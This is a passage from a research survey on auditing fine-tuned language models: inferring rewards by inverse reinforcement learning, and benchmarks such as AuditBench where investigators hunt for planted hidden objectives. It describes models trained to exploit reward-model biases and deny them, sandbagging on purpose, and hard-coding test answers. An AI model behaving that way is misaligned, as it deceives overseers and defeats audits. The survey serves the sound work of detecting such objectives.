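| Joselowitz and colleagues | A toxicity classifier | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | One linear layer |
| Bou and colleagues | A toxicity classifier; in a further test, a helpfulness reward model | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A distribution over linear layers |
| Beigi and colleagues | Five existing reward models | Mainly Llama 2 7B | A network with 98 million parameters |

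### How the three methods infer a reward

Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning treats the tuned model as an expert and looks for a reward that scores its responses as far as possible above other responses. Joselowitz and colleagues use a linear reward, $\hat R(y) = w\cdot h(y) + b$, where $h(y)$ is the base model's internal representation of the text $y$. They freeze the base model and learn only $w$ and $b$. For each pair of responses, let $d$ be the score of the tuned model's response minus the score of the reference model's. The loss is $-d$ if $d$ is positive and $-2d$ if it is negative, so $d = 2$ gives a loss of −2 and $d = -2$ gives a loss of 4. Doubling $w$ doubles every $d$, so the loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of $w$. The paper's algorithm limits its length to 1.

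This produces one reward even if many others would fit equally well. Bou and colleagues instead use a Bayesian method with three stages. In the first, they start with a wide bell-shaped distribution for every weight in a linear reward. They treat each pair of responses as if a judge had preferred the tuned model's, use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of that preference, and shift the distribution towards weights that make the observed pairs likely. If the distribution stays wide, many rewards fit. In the second stage, they split the data into five rounds, start each round from the previous round's distribution, and examine where the inferred reward is uncertain. In the third, they retrain the reference model using the average of the distribution as its reward.

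Beigi and colleagues use contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they mix one response $y^+$ from the tuned model with $K$ responses from the reference model (four by default) and train a network $R$ to pick out the tuned model's. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct pick:

$$-\log\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ doesn't appear in this loss. To see why, suppose we have the responses $y_0,\dots,y_K$ but don't know which one the tuned model wrote. If it wrote $y_i$, the probability of getting this set is

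$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{Z(x)}\prod_{j=0}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)$$

where $R$ is now the hidden reward divided by $\beta$. The equality comes from substituting the closed-form optimum for $\pi^*$. Both $Z(x)$ and the product on the right are the same for every $i$, so they cancel when we compare the candidates. What remains is $e^{R(x,y_i)}$ divided by the sum of the same term over all candidates.

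The three-response example confirms this. Suppose the tuned model writes one response and the reference model writes two, and the three are A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The formula gives $e^2/(1+e+e^2)$, or 0.665, as the probability that the tuned model wrote C. The models' actual probabilities give 0.529 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.079 for the case where the tuned model wrote C, 0.029 for the case where it wrote B and 0.011 for the case where it wrote A. C's share of the total is again 0.665.

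A network that minimises this loss therefore learns reward gaps from text, without needing either model's probabilities. It also doesn't need to count how often each long answer appears, because it can generalise from similar answers. It still can't recover the constant for each prompt or, without $\beta$, the reward's scale. With only one reference response, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry, so the same argument justifies the formula in the Bayesian method. In both cases, the argument assumes that the tuned model is the exact optimum.

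### Agreement with the hidden reward

For an initial toy demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues wrote 500 short sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]", half of them with toxic adjectives, and trained the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to complete them. The hidden reward used a word list to score non-toxic adjectives at about 0.5 and toxic ones at about −0.5, plus some noise. After tuning on this reward, the number of completions with a listed toxic adjective fell from 151 out of 500 to zero.

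The inferred reward classified the 500 sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Because half the sentences were toxic, this amounts to 80% accuracy, which is modest for a rule defined by a word list. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's τ) was 0.40, which is closer to the maximum than it appears. Even a perfect separation of toxic from non-toxic sentences would score only about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the calculation treats ties, because half of all possible pairs contain two sentences of the same kind, whose true rewards differ only by noise.

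The paper gives several accuracies that don't match for the larger experiments, which used a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward. The abstract reports up to 85%, while a figure caption gives 84.15% for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter one. An appendix reports that the larger model's inferred reward correctly classified 95.2% of the 250 toxic comments in a test set and 74.0% of the 250 non-toxic ones. The average is 84.6%, which fits the abstract. The 88.52% can't be a single result on this test set, because each comment counts for 0.2 percentage points. It may be an average over several runs or a result on other text.

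The smaller model's reward is less accurate in the appendix than in the caption. It missed half of the toxic comments, so its accuracy was about 75%. The best-supported accuracy figures are therefore 85% for the larger model and 75% for the smaller.

These accuracies measure agreement with human labels, but the experiment was meant to recover a particular reward model. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the hidden one on 72.0% of the comments. In 14.6% of cases, the inferred reward was right and the hidden one was wrong. These figures imply that the hidden reward model was right about 83% of the time. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 83% and unrelated errors would agree on about 73% of comments, so the inferred and hidden rewards agreed no more often than such classifiers would.

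The inferred reward therefore seems to have captured toxicity in general, but few of the hidden reward model's mistakes. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the 14.6% reflects an enhanced ability to detect toxicity. That would be useful in a toxicity filter, but an auditor wants to know about a reward's mistakes, because a model might learn to exploit them during training.

The choice of training pairs may explain this. Each pair contained one toxic and one non-toxic text, so the researchers had already specified which attribute the method should detect. They say they drew 50 texts of each kind at a time from 1,500 labelled comments in the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, intending to learn from "perfect demonstrations". If they used those comments in place of the models' own outputs, the inferred reward was an ordinary toxicity classifier and depended very little on what the tuned model had learnt.

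The inferred rewards were also more sensitive to wording than the hidden reward. When the researchers paraphrased a neutral comment about deleting a Wikipedia article, the hidden reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the larger model's inferred reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75.

Beigi and colleagues compared their inferred rewards directly with the hidden ones and found much closer agreement. In the table, rank correlation is Spearman's, and pairwise agreement is how often both rewards score the same response higher. The win rate comes from a retraining test described below.

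| Hidden reward model | Rank correlation | Pairwise agreement (%) | Win rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8 | 49.2 |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5 | 47.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1 | 48.9 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8 | 45.8 |

The abstract's correlation of 0.89 matches the best rank correlation, though the average was 0.865. It is also close to the average Pearson correlation, 0.885. The inferred and hidden rewards agreed on 89% to 93% of the responses in their top tenths, where a model that exploits its reward would be expected to end up. The rank correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and stopped improving at about 50,000.

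ArmoRM, which combines several objectives into one score, came last on every measure. One example can't show that mixed rewards are harder to recover in general. But developers usually train for several objectives at once, so this result may be the best guide to how well the method would work on a real chatbot.

Bou and colleagues measured how often the inferred reward ranks the tuned model's response above the reference model's for the same prompt. This accuracy was 75% for Llama 3.2 1B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B on the toxicity task. Even the hidden reward couldn't reach 100%, because the two models often write equally good responses. In the three-response example, the true rewards would rank the tuned model's response higher only 71% of the time, counting ties as half. To judge whether 75% is good, we'd need to know the toxicity classifier's own accuracy on the same pairs.

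The paper's accuracy and Brier score for the 1-billion-parameter model can't describe the same set of predictions. The reported Brier score (here, the average squared error of a predicted probability) is 0.053. But every wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25, so a predictor that is wrong a quarter of the time must score above 0.06.

The inferred reward distinguished individual toxic texts from non-toxic ones better for the larger model. Given one of each, it scored the non-toxic text higher 83% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model and 92% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model. For helpfulness, the figure was 70% for both models. Helpfulness is broader than toxicity, and a linear reward may be too simple to capture it at either model size.

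### Retraining on the inferred reward

In the retraining test, Joselowitz and colleagues tuned fresh copies of their models on the inferred rewards, then measured how likely those copies were to write toxic text when given prompts from a standard benchmark.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the hidden reward | Tuned on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
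| Pythia, 410 million | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because tuning on the hidden reward hardly reduced its toxicity. The smaller model provides better evidence, because tuning on either reward roughly halved its toxicity rate.

The same researchers also tried to infer a reward from failed tuning runs that had left the models almost unchanged. With the smaller model, the method still produced a reward, but that reward classified every test comment as non-toxic, and retraining with it raised the toxicity rate to 16.5%. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a way to diagnose poor training. An auditor would need labelled texts to test the inferred reward, however, because the method produces a reward whether or not tuning has changed the model.

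Bou and colleagues found that the results of retraining Llama 3.2 1B on a recovered reward depended on how many rounds of data they used. With the first-round reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text that stayed on topic, and its toxicity, averaged over five runs, fell about as much as with the hidden reward. The training curves also resembled those from the hidden reward.

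This might have been hard to predict from pairwise accuracy. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in a single round had an accuracy of 0.760, and one inferred in five rounds had 0.752. Sampled responses from a working model contain few meaningless fragments, so a reward can rank those responses well and still score fragments far too highly. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce fragments. This is another case of over-optimisation, with the inferred reward as the proxy.

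Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from the original tuned models with responses from models retrained on the inferred rewards. If GPT-4 couldn't distinguish them, each would win 50% of the time. The retrained models won 48.0% on average, which fits the paper's claim of win rates within 2% of 50%. But only three of the five retrained models were individually that close, and the ArmoRM version won 45.8%.

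They also compared their method with two others that copy the tuned model without producing a separate reward. The untuned reference model won 18.2% of comparisons with the tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the tuned model's responses raised this to 38.5%, and retraining on the inferred reward raised it to 48.1%. DPO, which treated the tuned model's responses as preferred to the reference model's, raised it to 49.6%. Since DPO made a slightly better copy without a separate reward, a good copy is weak evidence that the inferred reward explains the tuned model's behaviour.

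The copies also matched the tuned model less closely than the win rates suggest. The reference model's KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.046, and retraining on the inferred reward reduced it to 0.024, so about half of the difference remained. GPT-4 can rate two answers equally even when the models that wrote them behave quite differently.

### How much ambiguity the data remove

During a single run on the smaller Pythia model, Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the inferred reward. Eight classified toxicity about equally well but distributed their scores differently, with some heavily penalising toxic text and others heavily rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers consider this a strength, because each version could reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. But all eight came from the same data and the same run, so their differences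 show what the data left undetermined. The experiment gives no evidence that they reflect differences between people.

Bou and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity, which they measure by the volume of the distribution over rewards. The log-determinant, here the sum of the weights' log variances, was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds. They conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward more identifiable.

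The drop looks smaller per weight. Llama 3.2 1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, and if the inferred reward has one weight for each, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. It is also doubtful that the rounds themselves caused the drop, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same final distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. If the five-round version used more data, the extra data could explain the drop, and if it used the same data, the difference must come from approximations in the calculation.

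One such approximation treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others, which can hide the ambiguity the method is meant to measure. Suppose swearing and insults always appear together. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within 0.1, the true standard deviation of each weight is still about 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. An auditor using it would conclude that training penalised both swearing and insults by known amounts, although it might have penalised only one of them.

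Narrowing uncertainty also doesn't show that the hidden reward is in the set of rewards being considered. Suppose we fit a straight line to points on the curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1. With enough points, we become almost certain that the best line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1/6, even though the true relationship isn't linear. At $x = 2$, that line gives 1.83, while the curve gives 4.

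In Bou and colleagues' experiment, the hidden toxicity reward was a neural network, and the inferred rewards were linear functions of another model's representations. With enough data, the distribution over rewards will settle on the linear reward that best explains the sampled pairs, whether or not that reward predicts other text well. The results are consistent with this: accuracy was about 75% in both the single-round and five-round versions, although accuracy on single texts improved somewhat. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is a limitation and suggest richer reward functions for future work.

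The uncertainty estimates are still useful as a warning. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward was higher for an affected response than for an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, while the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance at telling them apart. For a linear reward, this variance is a weighted sum of squared distances from the training average, so it is almost guaranteed to correlate highly with a response's distance from the training data. The reported correlation of 0.989 is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the uncertainty reflects real ambiguity about the reward. An auditor could use the variance to flag unusual text, but it doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct for ordinary text.

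### From an inferred reward to a list of features

An accurate inferred reward may be no easier to interpret than the hidden one. Beigi and colleagues therefore apply a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of their reward network to split each score into contributions from individual features, as in SARM. They call the result a scorecard.

They use the scorecard to find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of giving a good answer. The procedure needs examples of responses already known to be hacked, usually 100 to 500 of them. It compares the average number of points each feature contributes to those responses with the feature's usual contribution. It flags a feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.

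On a task where the tuned model had learnt to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of these fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. On a task where the model refused too often, the method flagged 19 features concerning refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety.

Beigi and colleagues say the method found these patterns without being told what to look for. But it started from examples of overlong answers and needless refusals, and GPT-4o wrote the method's descriptions after seeing passages from those examples. Beigi and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they say that needing known examples restricts the method when nobody has anticipated the hacking.

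The flagged features helped detect other hacked responses. Given one hacked and one normal response, their combined contribution ranked the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time across three tasks, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward and 58% to 79% for simple rules designed for each task. The best simple rule, for overlong answers, scored 79% against the features' 88%, so the features' advantage was smallest where an obvious shortcut existed. The abstract also reports precision above 90%, but a summary of precision across all thresholds ranged from 0.78 to 0.84, so the higher figure could hold only at some thresholds.

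Changing the reward gave stronger evidence for the scorecard. When the researchers subtracted the flagged features' contribution from the reward and trained the model further, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best existing method they tested left refusals of harmless requests at 14.5%. If the flagged features were unrelated to needless refusals, subtracting their contribution should not have had such a specific effect.

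Another way to make an inferred reward readable is to write it as a program from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose reward functions in code, then keep and revise the ones that best explain an expert's behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, simple instruction-following tasks and the control of Android phones. Agents trained on the resulting code did well compared with agents trained on the true reward. The goals of those tasks are easy to write as code, and the researchers didn't try to explain how fine-tuning had changed a chatbot.

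### Conditions the experiments did not cover

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the target, which was a single attribute scored by a classifier. In the toxicity studies, they also chose prompts and training pairs where toxicity was the main difference. An auditor of an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't know which attribute to look for, and the tuning would probably have changed tone, length, formatting and factual caution at the same time.

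The models in these experiments were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each was tuned in a single stage from a known reference model. Commercial chatbots go through several tuning stages, and these methods would mix the effects of those stages, as the log ratio does, unless the developer released the intermediate models.

A reward that reproduces behaviour on the test prompts may also fail on others. Suppose that nearly all the toxic text in an experiment contains swearing. A reward that penalises swear words and a reward that penalises cruelty would score the samples almost identically, and retraining on either would give similar results on similar prompts. But their scores would differ for a politely worded insult, or for a history essay that quotes abuse. The toxicity experiments by Bou and colleagues used continuations of about 20 tokens, which leaves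 little room for such cases.

No independent group seems to have replicated any of the three studies. Bou and colleagues extended the earlier study by Joselowitz and colleagues to larger models and to helpfulness, but several of them had also worked on that study. Beigi and colleagues tested the widest range of rewards, including ArmoRM's mixture, but no other group appears to have tried their method on a much larger model.

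A more demanding experiment would tune two models on rewards that agree on ordinary prompts and differ on one rare kind of prompt. A sound method should report that either reward fits each model when it has only samples from ordinary prompts, and should identify the right one once it has a few samples from the rare kind.

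## Experiments that plant an objective and test whether it can be found

A recovered reward is a function that scores text. An auditor also has to say in words what the model tends to pursue, such as a favourite topic, a political loyalty or a habit of flattery. Researchers can test whether this is possible by deliberately training a goal or habit into a model (a planted objective) and asking investigators who don't know what it is to name it.

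### The auditing game

The best-known test of this kind is "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (Marks and colleagues, 2025). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the tested model as one trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. Two of these were that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs.

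The model's separate habits all served one objective: to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this objective. The work could take tens of researcher-hours. An investigator who notices the model putting chocolate in a strange recipe has found only a habit, and still has to work out what it has in common with a quirk in the model's Kotlin code.

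Investigators did worse in a later game, where they had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) and on which tasks. Two of the models were sandbagging. Kocher and colleagues report that the investigators classified only one of the five correctly.

Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because nobody can search for an objective after learning what it is. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

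### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional model, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

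The researchers put each behaviour into four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it with either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The resulting models often confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers trained half of the models to imitate conversations from which the confessions had been removed. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions.

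The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with the target, sometimes using an extra tool, then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool available to the agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0 |
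| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

Text completion gives the target text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. Honesty steering adds to the target's activations a direction that separates honest from dishonest responses. It made the agent less successful, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

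The planting method mattered as much as the tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The document-trained models were trained to continue raw text, so the tool may be retrieving the training documents more than revealing the behaviour. When the researchers planted the behaviour with conversations and hid it with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful.

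Tools that read the model's internal activity included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced the latter, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with the weaker form of hiding, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO to hide their objectives, the tools lowered the average success rate by more than three percentage points.

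The agent often failed to use good evidence. When text completion was available without the helper, the agent didn't try it in two thirds of runs. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the evidence was enough. The agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 15 with scaffolded text completion. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger agent might make better use of the evidence.

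The scoring is generous, since an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A real auditor would have to find out which guess was right. Some of the behaviours are also ones that an auditor might suspect in any chatbot, although blind guessing doesn't seem to help the agent much. The agent with chat alone named deference to users who are wrong, one of the most familiar chatbot faults, in only 17 of 64 runs.

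### Comparing activations before and after tuning

An investigator who has both the reference model and the tuned one can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the change can be visible even when the models process text unrelated to the tuning.

They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations halfway through each network. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the reference model's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the samples. This tends to cancel out whatever is particular to one text, leaving a list of numbers for each position that represents a constant shift.

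The researchers used two main methods to turn the shift into words. The first, Patchscope, uses a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers insert the shift at the end, and the model continues with words related to the shift. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the tuning, depending on the model. The second method, steering, adds a multiple of the shift to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

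The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the model had been tuned for. They tested the agent on 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learnt false facts from synthetic documents, while others had learnt to give bad advice or to play a guessing game with a secret word. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more (%) | Grade of 4 or more (%) |
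|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

The 91% figure mostly measures whether the agent found the subject. For a model that had learnt false facts about baking, naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2, and higher grades required particular facts. An auditor who learns that tuning involved finance has a good place to start, but doesn't yet know whether the model gives sound or reckless advice.

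Minder and colleagues see the ease of these results as a warning. They suspect overfitting, because when every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the reference model. Loss on the tuning documents rose in all three models tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so the constant shift was making those two worse at general prediction.

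If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the traces. Adding one part unrelated web text to ten parts tuning data reduced them substantially, and with equal parts, the agents' average fell to 2 or below. Some of this reduction may reflect a weaker objective, because the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model. The researchers also examined ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects and styles, and found minimal traces or none. They conclude that readable traces seem specific to narrow tuning, and advise against assuming that narrowly tuned models are realistic stand-ins for chatbots.

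A related method trains one set of features to represent the activations of both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to the features that differ between the two. In ten narrowly tuned models, it isolated features that caused the planted behaviours. The same warning applies, because narrowly tuned models are the easiest to read.

### Comparing output scores

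Kocher and colleagues got better results without looking inside the network. Their method compares logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Let $\Delta^v(x)$ be the tuned model's logit for token $v$ after text $x$, minus the reference model's. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x)} = \Delta^v(x) - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every token. At any one position, ranking tokens by their change in logit is therefore the same as ranking them by the log ratio, which is the implied reward up to a scale factor. The method amounts to reading the implied reward of the whole vocabulary on text that has nothing to do with the tuning.

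With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. A junk token can have a large log ratio in one context, but it reaches the top of the final count only if it rises consistently. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did and helped an agent more. This held for every tested mixture of tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text as tuning data.

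They also tried it on an open replica of the 2025 game's model, which exploits reward models. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic", and some were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Several of the highest were versions of "AI", the subject all the biases share. But the word "chocolate" doesn't show that the model adds chocolate to recipes, or why it would. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are too general to help much without the list of biases.

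The choice of text also affects what the method finds. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words ranked at the top only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor could miss a habit that depends on a rare trigger if none of the chosen text is close enough to that trigger.

### How much tuning contributes to one response

The methods above average over many texts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much tuning contributes to a model's processing of a single prompt. A language model has a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running state. At each layer, they feed the tuned model's current state to both the pretrained version of the layer and the tuned version. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They add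 up each component over all the layers at the prompt's last token. If the totals are $P$ and $F$, the tuning contribution is

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert F\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert + \lVert F\rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. If $\lVert P\rVert$ is 30 and $\lVert F\rVert$ is 10, the contribution is 0.25.

The measure gave the expected results in simple checks. When a piece of web text, which resembles pretraining data, was compared with a chat prompt, the web text scored lower at least 89% of the time for eight of nine models, and 63% of the time for the ninth. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) reduced the contribution. One kind translates a harmful request into a language with little training data. For Llama 2 13B, the contribution was highest in English, then Japanese, then Hungarian, and lowest in Swahili and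 Malayalam, which roughly follows how common the languages are on the web.

Increasing the size of the fine-tuning component by 25% also changed behaviour, raising Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues take this to mean that the tuning data represented those beliefs strongly. The experiment shows that tuning pushed the model towards agreeing with them, but it could have done so indirectly, for instance by making the model more likely to agree with statements in general.

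The division between the components also attributes part of tuning's effect to pretraining. Suppose a state is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two pretrained layers adds a copy of its input. In the pretrained model, the state goes from 1 to 2 to 4. If tuning changes only the first layer, making it add 1 more, the state goes from 1 to 3 to 6. Tuning causes the whole difference of 2 in the final state, but $F$ is only 1, because it counts what tuned layers add directly and leaves out the unchanged second layer's doubling of that addition.

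A low score on a harmful prompt is a useful sign to an auditor that safety training may not be working on that prompt. But the auditor can't infer the objective of the tuning from the score, because two models tuned towards opposite goals could have the same contribution on every prompt.

### Asking models about preferences they have been given

The easiest way to find an objective would be to ask the model. In early 2025, "Tell me about yourself" (Betley and colleagues) fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and found that the models could report the tendency with no examples in the prompt. "Self-Interpretability" (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) built on this work by planting preferences with exact numerical values.

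The researchers invented 100 choice problems, each with its own character. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options in each problem differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights.

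They then gave the models new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights the models had learnt. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the learnt ones.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
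| Also trained to report weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untuned models are an important control because they too could have guessed that people like high ceilings. Such guesses wouldn't help, since the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the learnt weights unexplained, though part of this comes from estimating those weights from only 50 choices per character.

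Training on accurate reports also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because the models' choices for these characters came from common sense, which could also produce the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined how they make decisions. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way, without any such examination. An accurate report is useful to an auditor either way, but the two explanations suggest that reports will fail in different situations.

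These models also had an easier task than a model under audit would, because the question named the five attributes. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. In that study, tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. But when asked to list its constraints, the tuned model scored only 0.16 out of 5, compared with 0.48 for the untuned one. When asked about individual ingredients, it answered more accurately than a classifier trained on its internal activations. The model seems to have had usable information about each ingredient that a general request didn't bring out. Auditors can often make only general requests, because they don't yet know what to ask about.

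### Training a model to describe its own tuning

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to get models to reveal what fine-tuning taught them when asked a general question. They planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They can attach the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from Llama and ask whether it has any unusual habits.

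On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, although the adapter's training included none of the benchmark's models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead is either six points or one. The adapter also worked on nine models tuned to answer harmful requests in code. A summarising program identified the behaviour from the adapter's answers in 57.8% of runs, though the answers never mentioned the code.

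The most informative result is from the replica of the 2025 model. Across 100 questions, its answers revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But none of the answers included the objective behind those behaviours, which was to score well with reward models. This may be because the adapter was trained on models with one main behaviour each.

### From planted objectives to unplanned ones

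When researchers plant an objective, they can describe it in a sentence and check any guess against that description. An objective that arises as a side effect of ordinary tuning might not have a one-sentence description. Several partly conflicting tendencies could produce the same behaviour, and two careful auditors might describe them differently without either being wrong. Success rates for finding planted objectives can't be applied to such objectives, because it isn't clear what would count as a success.

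Planted objectives are usually easier to find for other reasons too. The model typically learnt them last, from narrow data, and the investigator often has a copy of the model from just before. Shenoy and colleagues tested what happens without that copy. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they built the adapter from, the rate was 8% to 10%. The rate was zero without any adapter, so the method still worked without the earlier copy, but much less well.

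Planted objectives may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect. Marks et al. and AuditBench both trained their models to deny the planted behaviour, whereas developers would not train a model to deny a tendency they hadn't noticed. A tool that fails on an AuditBench model might therefore still find an ordinary side effect of training.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This is the closest thing to an unplanned objective whose content is known. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models describe themselves as more harmful, and that these descriptions shift back after corrective training. The effect was strong for models trained on bad trivia answers and weaker for those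 trained on bad code. The models' self-descriptions reflected a broad trait that the training examples never stated, but the trait was dramatic and the researchers knew to ask about it.

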